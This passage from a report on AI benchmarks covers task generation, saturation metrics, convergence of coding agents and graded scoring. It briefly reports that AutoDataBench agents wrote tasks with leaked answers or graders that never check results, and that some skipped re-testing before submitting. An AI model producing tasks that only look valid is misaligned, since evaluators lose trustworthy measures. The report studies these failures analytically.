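| GPT-5 | 9.0 ± 8.5 | 5.3 ± 12.8 | 13.2 ± 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 11.8 ± 10.5 | 7.4 ± 5.5 | 7.7 ± 5.2 |
| Grok 4 | 8.3 ± 4.3 | 5.0 ± 8.1 | 10.3 ± 12.4 |
| Random search | 13.1 ± 11.6 | 8.4 ± 10.5 | 21.3 ± 10.6 |

The paper's headline range of 5.3% to 13.2% comes from GPT-5. The paper describes this as a two- to fourfold improvement over the alternatives, but the gaps shrink by a factor of only 1.1 to 2.8 compared with the random search. The intervals are so wide that only the airline results suggest a clear advantage.

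Some of the remaining gap is sampling noise. The final airline test had only 50 tasks, so even a perfectly tuned generator would miss these four targets by about 5 points on average. Noise also makes the search look better than it is, because the best of ten noisy results is usually partly lucky. During the search, GPT-5's best airline settings came within 5.3 points of the target on 30 tasks, but they missed it by 13.2 points on new tasks.

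### Whether the difficulty holds for other models

Dsouza and colleagues also gave the tasks to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the airline tasks, both models had pass rates similar to o4-mini's. On the two kinds of puzzle, their pass rates were further from the targets, although settings that were harder for o4-mini were generally harder for them too. The paper concludes that difficulty transfers between models. The results support this for the order of the settings by difficulty, but much less for the pass rates. The three models were also of roughly the same generation.

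A pass rate set for o4-mini can't hold for much stronger models, which would pass most of the tasks that o4-mini passes half the time. The makers can run the loop again for a newer model, but that produces a different benchmark, on which a score of 50% represents more ability than on the old one.

Hitting the target also doesn't show that individual tasks have the right difficulty. If half of the tasks are trivial and half are impossible, the pass rate is 50%, but the results barely distinguish agents of similar ability. The designer model receives only the overall pass rate, so it can't distinguish this set from one in which every task is a fair challenge. Dsouza and colleagues assume that the generator's solutions are correct, and many domains have no generator for which that assumption is safe.

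Raising the difficulty can introduce faults even when a program computes the answers. *VeRA* (2026) generates variants of contest mathematics questions and computes their answers with a program. All 220 ordinary new questions passed an expert audit, but only 1,733 of the 2,299 hardened ones (75%) passed at first. Repairs fixed another 454. TASTE reruns its verifier after hardening to catch such faults, and AutoGym repairs its drafts, though neither aims at a stated pass rate.

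### Requiring that the model sometimes succeeds

*AutoDataBench* tests whether agents can write a task at the right level for a given model. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDataBench*, are interested in training data, where a task is useless if the model always solves it or never does. An agent gets an existing task and the records of six attempts at it by DeepSeek V4 Pro, the target model. It has 45 minutes to write a new task. The score is

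score = gate × difficulty × quality

The gate is 0 if the new task has a disqualifying defect, such as a leaked answer, a grader that never checks the result, or a plot that copies the original with the names changed, and 1 otherwise. Difficulty is 1 if the target model solves the new task in one to four of six attempts, and 0 otherwise. Quality measures how many of the target model's weak points from the original task recur in the new one, and covering about 60% of them earns full marks. The agent doesn't see the list.

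In one example, the original task was to find a customer's urgent email and post a summary, and the target model succeeded in all six attempts. Kimi K3 then wrote a new task with ten overnight alerts, in which the agent must report only the critical incidents that no later email has closed. The target model succeeded in two of six attempts.

Across five agents, only 15% to 25% of the new tasks fell within the range. Kimi K3 had the highest score, 0.184. It got 21.3% of its tasks into the range, 90% of those passed the gate, and their average quality was 0.967. DeepSeek V4 Pro, writing tasks for itself, got the most tasks into the range, which is easy to do by copying the original, but it had the lowest score because more than half of those tasks failed the gate.

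The agents' records show how some of them missed the target difficulty. Some added a condition that would have made the target model fail, then spelled it out in the instructions to be fair, which removed the difficulty. Others ran the target model once, made a large change and submitted the result without another run. Kimi K3's score rose to 0.541 when it had 180 minutes instead of 45, presumably because it had time to test and adjust. But Luo and colleagues also used a higher reasoning setting for the longer runs, so the extra time may not explain the whole increase.

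Six attempts give a rough measure of a task's difficulty. If the target range is one to four passes, a task with a true pass rate of 50% will fall outside it 12.5% of the time, and a task with a true pass rate of 90% will fall inside it 11% of the time.

Requiring at least one success removes every task that is impossible to pass, which avoids the main side effect of the Humanity's Last Exam filter. Like any rule that drops unsolved tasks, it also removes sound tasks that are too hard for the target model, which a benchmark needs to stay useful for later models.

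### Can a model write a task it can't solve?

There is a simple argument that a model can't write such tasks. Li and colleagues give a version of it when they call the difficulty of a model's questions "upper-bounded" by its own capabilities. It has two premises:

- To grade a task, its author needs the correct answer.
- Whoever has the correct answer can solve the task.

If both are true, a model can solve every task it can write and grade. The evidence supports this when the author has no advantage over the solver. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote economics questions from memory, it and Claude 3 Opus answered all of them correctly, and the median model scored 95%. GPT-6.1 Sol also averaged 95% on the image questions it wrote for BenchHarness.

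The second premise fails when an author starts with the answer. A program can quickly multiply two large primes and ask for the factors, which are far harder to recover. BeTaL's arithmetic puzzles use the same idea. The generator applies a sequence of operations to a number, then gives the solver only the first and last numbers and asks for a sequence that connects them. The generator already has an answer, even if it couldn't solve the puzzle from those two numbers. Authors can also build agentic tasks this way, for example by inserting a bug into working code.

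However, building a task forward doesn't guarantee that it is hard. In BeTaL's puzzles, each operation uses the current number twice, so subtraction always gives 0 and division always gives 1. Many long sequences therefore have short equivalents, and the designers missed the hard target by more in this domain than in any other.

Benchmark builders can also make a task harder by withholding information that was used to write it. AutoBencher gives GPT-4 Turbo a Wikipedia article to write questions from, but doesn't show the article to the solvers. On economics questions, this raised the best model's error rate from zero to 32%. Much of that difficulty comes from recalling obscure facts, and it would largely disappear if the solver could search the web. The question writer's advantage can last longer in an agentic task. For example, the person who writes an office task knows which of several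 thousand records matter because they put those records there, while the agent has to find them.

The first premise fails when the grader can measure a result directly. One of the original tasks in *AutoDataBench* is to find settings for a small neural network that make it describe a magnet in its lowest-energy state. The grader calculates the energy of any submission exactly, and no submission can physically go below the true minimum, so the grader can recognize a result better than any its author has found. The answer can also come from later events. A model can write a question about next month's inflation rate without knowing the rate, and forecasts can be graded once the official figure is published, although a single forecast may be right by luck.

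Direct measurement works best for ranking submissions. A pass mark is harder to choose, because authors who set it above their own best result can't be sure anyone can reach it.

Extra computation weakens the argument in a different way. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts and can recognize a correct solution, perhaps by running tests. In 50 independent attempts, it has a 99.5% chance of finding one. It can then use the problem as a task, even though it would usually fail that task in a single attempt. The premises still hold, but "ability" now means what the author can do with all its resources, and a solver with the same resources would find the task easy.

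### Grading without an answer key

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, grade answers without an answer key. They expect that people will soon be unable to write or check questions hard enough for frontier models. In their method, an answer counts as correct if no critic can prove a specific error in it. Checking one alleged error, such as a counterexample to a step in a proof, is much easier than checking a whole solution.

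Marro and colleagues tried this with eight models on mathematics. Each model wrote a question and its own answer in each of 44 fields. The other models then looked for faults, and a single confirmed objection removed the question. Next, the other models answered the remaining questions, and the model that wrote each question either accepted an answer or pointed to an error. A panel of models judged the disputes, and people decided when the panel wasn't unanimous. Finally, the researchers fitted a one-parameter item response model in which a question's difficulty is the sum of one term for the model that wrote it and one for the question itself.

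The resulting ranking of solvers correlated at 0.85 with scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest. Finding errors seems to be easier than avoiding them. With GPT-5.4 as the reference, the models were right 88% to 96% of the time as critics, while their accuracy on their own answers ranged from 16% to 99%. Replacing the human adjudicators with weak models such as GPT-3.5 barely changed the ranking, perhaps partly because people had ruled on only 61 claims in the main experiment.

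This is good evidence against the first premise, since a judge can grade an answer without being able to produce one. It is weaker evidence that a model can write tasks beyond its own ability, because a question stays in only if its author's own answer survives every critic. Weak models were also poor authors. Even with five tries per field, GPT-3.5 produced an acceptable question in only 8 of the 44 fields, while the four frontier models succeeded in all of them. Skill at writing hard questions correlated at 0.69 with skill at answering them, but with eight models that figure is very uncertain.

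An answer that survives criticism can still be wrong. When two models gave answers to the same question that no critic had refuted, the answers contradicted each other 4.2% of the time, so at least one was wrong. For pairs of frontier models the figure was at most 0.4%, but they may agree because they make the same mistakes. The method also depends on errors that someone can identify and check. Mathematics and much of programming have such errors, but a business strategy or a research plan often doesn't. An author who can't build that kind of task from a known answer or wait for a measurable outcome has no obvious way around the original argument.

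## What saturation means and how it is measured

A fixed benchmark gets easier relative to the models that take it, however carefully its makers set the difficulty. People call it saturated once its scores stop telling them much, but they use the word for at least four different situations:

- a model scores close to 100%;
- a model does as well as people do;
- models have mastered the kind of task that the benchmark samples;
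- the leading models' scores are too close together to tell the models apart.

Any of these can happen without the others. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's September 2026 launch announcement, reports a score of 99.9% and calls the benchmark saturated. But the next-best model in the announcement, Claude Opus 5, scored 30.2%, so the benchmark still clearly separated the leading models. The 99.9% also depends on a harness that uses OpenAI's own way of managing long conversations. The same model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark.

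ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. "Human level" would mean something else if the baseline included people who didn't complete the level, or if it came from expert players instead of about 500 members of the public.

A perfect score on a benchmark doesn't guarantee that a model has mastered the skill being tested. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. The model might have trained on material about those vulnerabilities, so OpenAI built a second test using vulnerabilities from the previous three months, and the model scored 39%. The newer vulnerabilities may have been harder to exploit, but the 100% clearly didn't mean that the model could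 exploit almost any vulnerability.

Leading models can also tie at a low score. On APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, the four best models before June 2026 scored between 40.8% and 45.3%, with margins of error of more than 6 points. Then Claude Fable 5 came out and scored 65.5%, as Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports. The earlier tie reflected the limits of the models at the time, since the benchmark still had plenty of room for higher scores.

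### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, give the two kinds of tie different names. A benchmark is *saturated* if it meets two conditions:

1. The scores of the top models are statistically indistinguishable.
2. Those scores are close to the benchmark's ceiling, the highest score that a model can realistically reach.

A benchmark that meets only the first condition is *stagnated*. APEX-SWE was stagnated before Claude Fable 5. In slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first ARC-AGI benchmark as another example, because its scores stayed low for years before rising. That benchmark now meets both conditions, since by September 2026 the five best models in OpenAI's announcement scored between 97.5% and 98.5% on it.

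The definition doesn't include human performance. Akhtar and colleagues point out that reliable human baselines are often missing, and that a benchmark can still distinguish between models after they pass the human score.

The ceiling is often below 100% because some tasks are broken, and it is hard to locate because nobody knows exactly how many. Akhtar and colleagues therefore use the best score so far as a stand-in. The best model always has that score, so the second condition is always met, and their measurements can't be used to distinguish saturation from stagnation. They acknowledge that the two are difficult to separate with the data available.

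### The saturation index

Their index compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the gap that chance could produce. Let s₁ and s₅ be the two scores, written as fractions, and n the number of tasks. The calculation has three steps:

SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the scores. Its formula divides by the square root of n, which the paper calls the effective sample size, instead of the usual n. S is 1 if the five models tie exactly and falls toward 0 as the gap grows. The paper calls saturation very high if S is at least 0.9, high from 0.7, moderate from 0.3, low from 0.01 and very low below that.

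For example, the best model might score 80% on a 500-task benchmark and the fifth-best 76%. The effective sample size is √500 = 22.4, so the standard error of the gap between the two scores is √((0.8 × 0.2 + 0.76 × 0.24) / 22.4) = 0.124. The gap of 0.04 is 0.32 standard errors, which gives S = exp(−0.32²) = 0.90, or very high saturation.

If all 500 tasks count, SE drops to 0.026, the gap between the same two scores becomes 1.53 standard errors, and S is 0.10, which is low saturation.

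The next table keeps the scores at 80% and 76% and changes only the number of tasks.

| Tasks | Effective sample | S | S if all tasks count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| 500 | 22 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 0.79 | below 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.63 | below 0.001 |

Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With the usual formula, the largest ones would have tiny standard errors and would almost never count as saturated. This reason is practical, not statistical, since a larger test does measure more precisely. Correlation between tasks that share a source can hardly justify treating 500 tasks as 22. In the example two sections back, where tasks came in groups of ten, 500 tasks would be equivalent to about 260 independent ones.

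Using the square root of the number of tasks also makes the paper's test of statistical similarity very lenient. The test treats two models as similar if their scores differ by at most 1.96 standard errors. On a 500-task benchmark where the best model scores 80%, the fifth-best model would count as similar with any score above roughly 54%. If the standard error were calculated from all 500 tasks, the limit would be about 75%.

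The paper's saturation labels can conflict with the 1.96 rule. On Humanity's Last Exam, it finds a gap of 11.4 points between the first and fifth models, or 1.23 standard errors, which makes them indistinguishable under the rule. Yet S is 0.22, and the paper describes the benchmark as low in saturation with strong power to discriminate. That description is probably right, because the gap is nearly nine standard errors when all 2,500 questions are counted.

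The index is better for ranking benchmarks than for deciding whether a given benchmark is saturated. When Akhtar and colleagues recalculated it with all tasks counted, the order of the benchmarks changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% kept the same label. When they compared the first model with the third instead of the fifth, 48% kept the same label.

Because the index depends on only two models, one outlier can also change it completely. With Mercor's own margins of error for APEX-SWE, adding Claude Fable 5 lowers S to practically zero, even though the next four models are as hard to tell apart as before.

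### The study of 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks. They started with the 190 benchmarks used in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and kept only those that appeared in at least five reports. They also included some from highly cited papers, and dropped any benchmarks with unclear scoring or outdated leaderboards. They then added others, such as multilingual benchmarks, to fill gaps. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's properties, including its age, its size and who wrote the questions.

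Saturation was high or very high in 29 of the 60 benchmarks, including 14 where it was very high. Counting all tasks can only lower S, so the usual formula could put at most 29 benchmarks in these two categories for the same scores. The 29 also include some stagnated benchmarks. LiveBench, which its makers update regularly to limit training exposure, has an S of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%.

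The paper tested several explanations:

| Property | Finding |
|---|---|
| Age | 43% of benchmarks under two years old were saturated, and 55% of those over five years old |
| Number of test items | Larger benchmarks were less saturated |
| Private test data (4 of 60) | No detectable difference from public benchmarks |
| Open-ended answers (31 of 60) | No detectable difference from multiple choice and similar formats |
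| Questions built from templates (14 of 60) | No significant difference |
| More than one language (16 of 60) | Less saturated, but these benchmarks were also 16 months younger on average |
| Questions curated by experts | Less saturated than others of similar age |

In a regression that included all these properties and others, age and size were the most consistent predictors. The result for size is partly built into the index, because when two benchmarks have identical scores, the larger one always gets a lower S, as the table of task numbers above shows. Testing whether large benchmarks resist saturation better for any other reason would require a measure that doesn't contain n.

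The raw difference by age was small and not statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers keep optimizing against a fixed target until the leading scores converge, though they say the data don't identify the cause. A simpler explanation is that people writing questions in 2019 aimed them at that year's models, so the questions are easy for current models even if no developer ever optimized for them. Telling these explanations apart would require following the same benchmarks over time, and the study looked at each one at only one point in time.

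Four private benchmarks are too few to support the slides' claim that private test sets do "not prevent saturation". Even the best possible result for private data, with none of the four saturated, wouldn't have been significant at the usual 5% level, because it would have a 7% chance of occurring if private benchmarks became saturated at the overall rate of 29 in 60. Keeping tasks private may still protect against training exposure, which can raise scores without bringing the leading models any closer together.

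The finding on expert curation is plausible but weak, because benchmarks with different kinds of curation also differed a lot in age. The paper names ARC-AGI as an expert-made benchmark that had stayed unsaturated for years. The first ARC-AGI is now saturated, so expert curation may only have delayed saturation.

It is also unclear how far this applies to agents. Only four of the 60 benchmarks are clearly agentic: SWE-bench, τ-bench and two versions of Terminal-Bench. Agentic benchmarks typically have between 50 and a few hundred tasks, so the index tends to rate them as saturated. The index also doesn't account for the considerable variation between runs of the same agent, and it treats two models' scores as independent instead of comparing the models task by task.

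### Coding agents on SWE-bench Verified

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes that kind of comparison using only published results for 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, each a combination of model and harness. The two best submissions each solved 396 of the 500 tasks, or 79.2%.

The top ten submissions all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51. Only the remaining 164 tasks, about a third of the benchmark, could affect the order of the top ten. The top two submissions had different results on only 36 tasks. Across all 134 submissions, 94% of the tasks separated at least one submission from another, so most tasks become uninformative only when the comparison is limited to the leaders.

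The leading agents mostly solve the same tasks. When Liu and colleagues compared pairs of submissions that had each solved at least 370 tasks, the stronger one typically solved 93.5% of the tasks that the weaker one solved. If the successes had been spread over the tasks at random, the overlap would have been about 77%.

To test whether two submissions really differ, the researchers used McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks that one solves and the other doesn't. Adjacent submissions in the top 30 typically disagreed on about 61 tasks. Suppose submission A solves 35 of these and submission B solves the other 26. If the two were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least that uneven would happen about 30% of the time. The lead would have to reach 17 tasks, or 3.4 points, to be significant at the 5% level.

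The typical lead between neighbors was one task, and none of the 29 neighboring pairs in the top 30 differed significantly. Of all 435 possible pairs, 194 differed significantly, or 41 after a strict correction for making so many comparisons. The ranking therefore supports two or three broad groups rather than 30 separate places. With three groups, the top group contains the best eight submissions, which range from 76.4% to 79.2%.

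To check the method, Liu and colleagues ran the same test on the original SWE-bench, which has 2,294 tasks and 24 submissions scoring between 0.2% and 52.6%. The test separated 14 of the 23 pairs of submissions with neighboring scores. A benchmark with more tasks and a wider range of agents can still produce a meaningful ranking.

They also tried removing the tasks that no longer separate any agents. Scoring the top 30 on only the 209 tasks that divided the top 20 more than doubled the spread of scores, from 8.8 to 18.7 points. But the number of neighbors in the ranking that could be told apart stayed at zero, because the removed tasks had no effect on the paired test. Removing them makes testing cheaper and the differences look larger, but adds no evidence that the agents differ.

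New tasks help separate two agents only if the stronger agent solves most of the tasks that one solves and the other fails. Separating a typical pair of agents ranked next to each other near the top would take about 26,000 tasks like the existing ones. If exactly one of the two agents solved 11% of the tasks, and the same agent succeeded on 60% of those, about 900 tasks would be enough.

Fitted discrimination, the item response measure of how sharply a task separates models, can be high even for tasks that do not separate the strongest agents from each other. The tasks that all or none of the top ten agents solved had a higher average discrimination (2.52) than the other 164 (1.82), because they separate the weak agents of 2023 from the strong ones of 2025 extremely well. Anyone who uses discrimination to choose tasks should therefore estimate it from agents close to the ones being compared.

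Most of the study's limitations strengthen its case against treating small gaps as real. Each submission ran only once, so the tests don't account for variation between runs. The harness also varies between submissions, and those that used the same model in different harnesses typically differed by 15.6 points, more than the spread of the whole top 30. But a test that fails to separate two agents doesn't prove they are equally good.

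All these submissions date from 2023 to 2025. By June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had reached 95.5% and Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0%, according to figures R&D World (2026) took from Anthropic's system card. Claude Fable 5 failed only 25 tasks, so it must have solved at least 26 of the 51 that none of the top ten had solved. In Akhtar and colleagues' terms, the leaderboard had stagnated near 79%, well below its ceiling. Some of the remaining tasks were faulty, so part of the later rise may come from training exposure. The benchmark now looks close to saturated, but not for every leading model, since Claude Opus 4.8, at 88.6%, is about four standard errors behind Claude Mythos 5.

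A benchmark can also produce a tie between agents that differ in ability. Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and two other models scored within 0.9 points of one another on DeepSWE, but Vrdoljak and colleagues found them spread over 34.8 points on ExpertCrowd-SWE. Pass/fail scoring may be part of the reason, because it ignores how much of a task an agent finished. Even on ExpertCrowd-SWE, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were statistically tied on average, yet their scores differed by at least 40 points on 14 of the 100 tasks.

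### How quickly top scores have risen

The table shows an earlier and a more recent top score for five agentic benchmarks. The June scores come from R&D World's collection of developers' figures, and the September scores come from OpenAI and ARC Prize. The launch score for ARC-AGI-3 comes from *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026). The other two scores come from OpenAI's audits of the SWE-bench family.

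| Benchmark | Released | Earlier top score | More recent top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 2024 | 80.9% (February 2026) | 95.5% (June 2026) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 2025 | 23.3% (at release) | 80.3% (June 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 2026 | 0.5% (at release) | 62.7%, or 99.9% with OpenAI's harness (September 2026) |
| OSWorld | 2024 | 85.4% on OSWorld-Verified (June 2026) | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (September 2026) |
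| Terminal-Bench | 2025 | 88.0% on version 2.1 (June 2026) | 57.9% on version 4.0 (September 2026) |

The scores in the last two rows fell because harder versions replaced the old ones, and the OSWorld 2.0 score also includes partial credit and covers only tasks that work offline. Terminal-Bench went through two new versions in about three months. Claude Opus 5 led version 3.0 with 43.5%, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Replacing the tasks leaves room for better models to score higher, but nobody can measure progress by comparing 88.0% on one version with 57.9% on another. To track progress across versions, an evaluator has to run some of the same models on both.

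Some of these figures are probably already out of date. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, at the top of its combined index in November.

Scores on SWE-Bench Pro and ARC-AGI-3 were at first low enough to make both benchmarks look very hard, but they rose above 60% in less than a year. A low first score is therefore a poor predictor of how long a benchmark will last. When one model scores far above the rest, as on ARC-AGI-3 in September, the benchmark will still distinguish between models until the others catch up, but it can no longer measure further improvement in the leader.

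### When saturation is good news

A saturated benchmark can be evidence that models have mastered a task, which is what developers want. Akhtar and colleagues require that the benchmark be valid and measure a clearly defined ability. If a company's agent has to cancel bookings according to a fixed policy, and several models do this correctly on a large, varied set of sound tasks, the company has learned what it needed to know. It can keep the tasks to check that later versions of the agent haven't become worse.

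A tie also simplifies the choice between models, because a buyer can decide on price and speed. Artificial Analysis rates GPT-6.2 Sol level with GPT-6 Astra on its combined index, at about 15% of the cost per task. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest that organizations report a few groups of comparable models, with each model's cost and speed, instead of a strict ranking.

Saturation supports conclusions only about the kinds of tasks in the benchmark. ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra's result a major milestone, but adds that ARC-AGI-3 has fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world, and that saturating it doesn't prove general intelligence. Akhtar and Reuel consider saturation most harmful on a benchmark with known faults, because people may then believe that a question about models' abilities is settled when it isn't. A good way to check a high score is to test the leading models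 on new tasks of the same kind. If they score as well as they did on the old tasks, they have probably mastered that kind of task. A fall like the one from 100% to 39% on newer vulnerabilities means that the old score overstated the models' ability.

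## Pass/fail scoring, graded scoring and the use of transcripts

Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, argue that much of what looks like saturation comes from the scoring. Most graders reduce a run, which may have taken hours and thousands of steps, to one pass or fail. That result carries too little information to rank models of similar ability, and it gives no credit for doing better than the reference solution. When the leading models tie on a benchmark, its makers usually write harder tasks, but they may also be able to get more information from the tasks they already have.

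### Too coarse to rank close rivals

Dong, Zhan and Hu compared the top ten agents on the leaderboards of SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and OSWorld-Verified. On all three, no agent differed significantly from its neighbor in the ranking. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0, none of the 45 possible pairs differed significantly. Liu and colleagues had already found no significant differences between neighbors on SWE-bench Verified.

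The statistical test would detect a gap of about 6.3 points 80% of the time, but the largest gap between agents ranked next to each other on SWE-bench Verified was 1.4 points. Two years earlier, in September 2024, the top ten agents' scores spanned 19.2 points, and the test could separate them into three groups. By September 2026 the top ten spanned 3.6 points, and the test could not separate them into groups. There was still room for improvement, because each agent solved only 76% to 80% of the tasks while the ten together solved 91%.

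Grading errors add to the problem because they affect some agents more than others, which can change the ranking. The strengthened tests from SWE-ABS, which catch wrong patches that the original tests let through, rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches. The share ranged from 10.8% to 23.2% among the top 30 agents, and Dong, Zhan and Hu put the real variation, after allowing for chance, at about 2 percentage points. For an agent that passes three-quarters of the tasks, that is about 1.5 points of score, while adjacent agents in the ranking are typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart.

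Better tests did help identify the leaders. With the corrected verdicts, the number of agents that couldn't be separated from the best one fell from 23 to five. The correction also reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighboring pairs that hadn't been exactly tied. However, deleting the same share of each agent's passes at random reversed about as many, so the order of neighbors was already mostly noise.

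The 17.7% figure is probably too high, since SWE-ABS seems to reject some correct patches. A lower figure would weaken the point about grading errors but wouldn't affect the ties, which appear in the original verdicts.

### No credit beyond the reference

*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on problems from 40 past contests on the programming site AtCoder. In one problem, contestants get a long list of pickups and deliveries and must write a program that plans a short route. Nobody knows the shortest possible route, so contestants compete on how short theirs is, a difference that pass/fail scoring can hide. The benchmark converts an agent's rank among the human contestants into a performance score, usually between 0 and 3,500, using a method similar to chess ratings.

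Dong, Zhan and Hu rescored the released results of 145 models. The top ten formed three groups when scored by contest performance. Under a pass/fail rule, where a run passed if it at least matched the median human contestant, the same ten formed one group, and five models passed 39 of the 40 problems. Nearly half of all runs beat the median human, and the pass/fail rule scored them all the same. Giving partial credit to runs below the median didn't separate the top ten. Keeping pass/fail below the median and grading only the margin above it restored all three groups.

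They repeated the comparison on four other sets of tasks that record a quantity for each run. The table shows how many groups the top ten models fall into, with more groups meaning a finer ranking.

| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Pass/fail | Partial credit up to the reference | Credit beyond the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune (faster numerical code) | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
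| SWE-fficiency (faster code in large projects; 7 models) | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench (data-science contests) | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| METR's tasks | 3.7% | 3 | 3 | no data |

Giving credit for results better than the reference made it much easier to tell models apart on ALE-Bench and slightly easier on AlgoTune, but it made the ranking coarser on MLE-bench. Pass/fail scoring by medals already separated the leading models on MLE-bench, few runs beat the gold-medal reference, and a few extreme values in the contest metrics made the averages noisier. The evidence that the scoring method causes saturation therefore comes mainly from ALE-Bench, since pass/fail scoring still worked on the other two benchmarks.

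*SWE-fficiency* also shows that a graded score can distinguish models less well than a pass rate. In each of its 498 tasks, an agent must speed up existing code without breaking the project's tests. Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) divide the agent's speedup by the expert's, so an agent that makes a program 1.2 times as fast where the expert made it 5 times as fast gets 1.2/5 = 0.24. They rejected a pass rate because they expected it to be near 0% at first and near 100% later. Yet their official score put all seven models in one group, while a pass/fail rule separated them into four groups.

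The reason is that the official score uses the harmonic mean across tasks, which low values dominate. Suppose an agent matches the expert on three tasks and breaks the tests on a fourth, where the expert achieved a tenfold speedup. The failure counts as no speedup, so the agent scores 0.1 on that task, a tenth of the expert's speedup. The ordinary average is 0.78, but the harmonic mean is 4/(1 + 1 + 1 + 10) = 0.31.

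### Why a higher bar only moves the range

A pass/fail task distinguishes only between agents whose ability is near its passing threshold. If the median human's score is too easy to beat, the threshold can be raised, for example to the contest winner's score. This separates some of the agents that all passed before, but weaker agents that the old threshold separated now all fail.

Dong, Zhan and Hu tested this by splitting the ALE-Bench models into 46 released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later.

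| Scoring rule | Groups in the earlier top ten | Groups in the later top ten | Earlier models with zero on every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the median human | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| Match the contest winner | 1 | 2 | 89% |
| Bar chosen to separate the earlier models | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Six bars per task | 2 | 3 | 0% |
| Log-ratio score, derived below | 2 | 3 | 0% |

No single pass mark separated the leading models in both periods. Even when each task had its own pass mark, set at the score that half of the earlier models reached, the later top ten models tied. Using several pass marks per task did separate the leaders, because each mark covers a different range of ability. A continuous score works like a very large number of pass marks.

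The experiment kept the tasks fixed, but a real new version of a benchmark also brings new tasks, which may separate agents in ways that a higher bar can't. The release dates of 63 of the later models are estimates, although the 32 models with verifiable dates gave the same number of groups. With only 40 tasks, the difference between two groups and three is uncertain.

### A score with room above the reference

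Dong, Zhan and Hu derive their proposed score from two requirements. Let J be the measured quantity, such as running time, J_base its value for a weak baseline, and J_ref its value for the reference solution.

1. *Units don't matter.* Switching from seconds to minutes mustn't change the score, so the score can depend only on the ratio x = J/J_base.
2. *Successive improvements add up.* An agent that improves the result by a factor x and then by a factor y earns the credit for x plus the credit for y, so f(xy) = f(x) + f(y).

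The only continuous functions that meet the second requirement have the form f(x) = k log x. Giving the reference solution a score of 1 fixes k at 1/log(J_ref/J_base), so

score = log(J/J_base) / log(J_ref/J_base)

Any result below 0 becomes 0, and any result above 3 becomes 3. A run that fails the correctness check also scores 0, however fast it is. The benchmark's score is the average over tasks.

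Suppose a program takes 60 seconds, and an expert's change cuts this to 15. An agent's version takes 7.5 seconds. Its score is

log(7.5/60) / log(15/60) = (−2.08) / (−1.39) = 1.5

A shorter time is better, so both time ratios are below 1 and both logarithms are negative, which makes their quotient positive. Speedups give the same score, since log 8/log 4 is also 1.5. Putting a time ratio in the numerator and a speedup in the denominator would give −1.5, and this excellent run would score 0 after the floor is applied.

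| Running time | Speedup | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 90 s | 0.67 | 0 (floored from −0.29) |
| 30 s | 2 | 0.5 |
| 15 s | 4 | 1 |
| 7.5 s | 8 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 s | 120 | 3 (clipped from 3.45) |

A linear score would depend on whether the result was recorded as time saved or as speedup. Suppose the starting time is 60 seconds, the expert reaches 15 seconds and another run reaches 0.5 seconds. Dividing the time saved in that run by the time the expert saved gives a score of 59.5/45 = 1.32. The speedups are 120x for the run and 4x for the expert, so dividing their gains over the starting 1x gives 119/3 = 39.7, enough to outweigh dozens of other tasks.

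The logarithmic score also needs a limit, because a reference that barely beats the baseline makes the denominator tiny. In one SWE-fficiency task, the expert's version was 1.001 times as fast as the original. Without the limit, an agent whose version was 1.1 times as fast would score about 95, and this one task would account for a third of the total score. Dong, Zhan and Hu would exclude such tasks. They describe the limit of 3 as a convention. The limit affected 4% of ALE-Bench runs, and lowering it to 2 or removing it left the number of groups unchanged.

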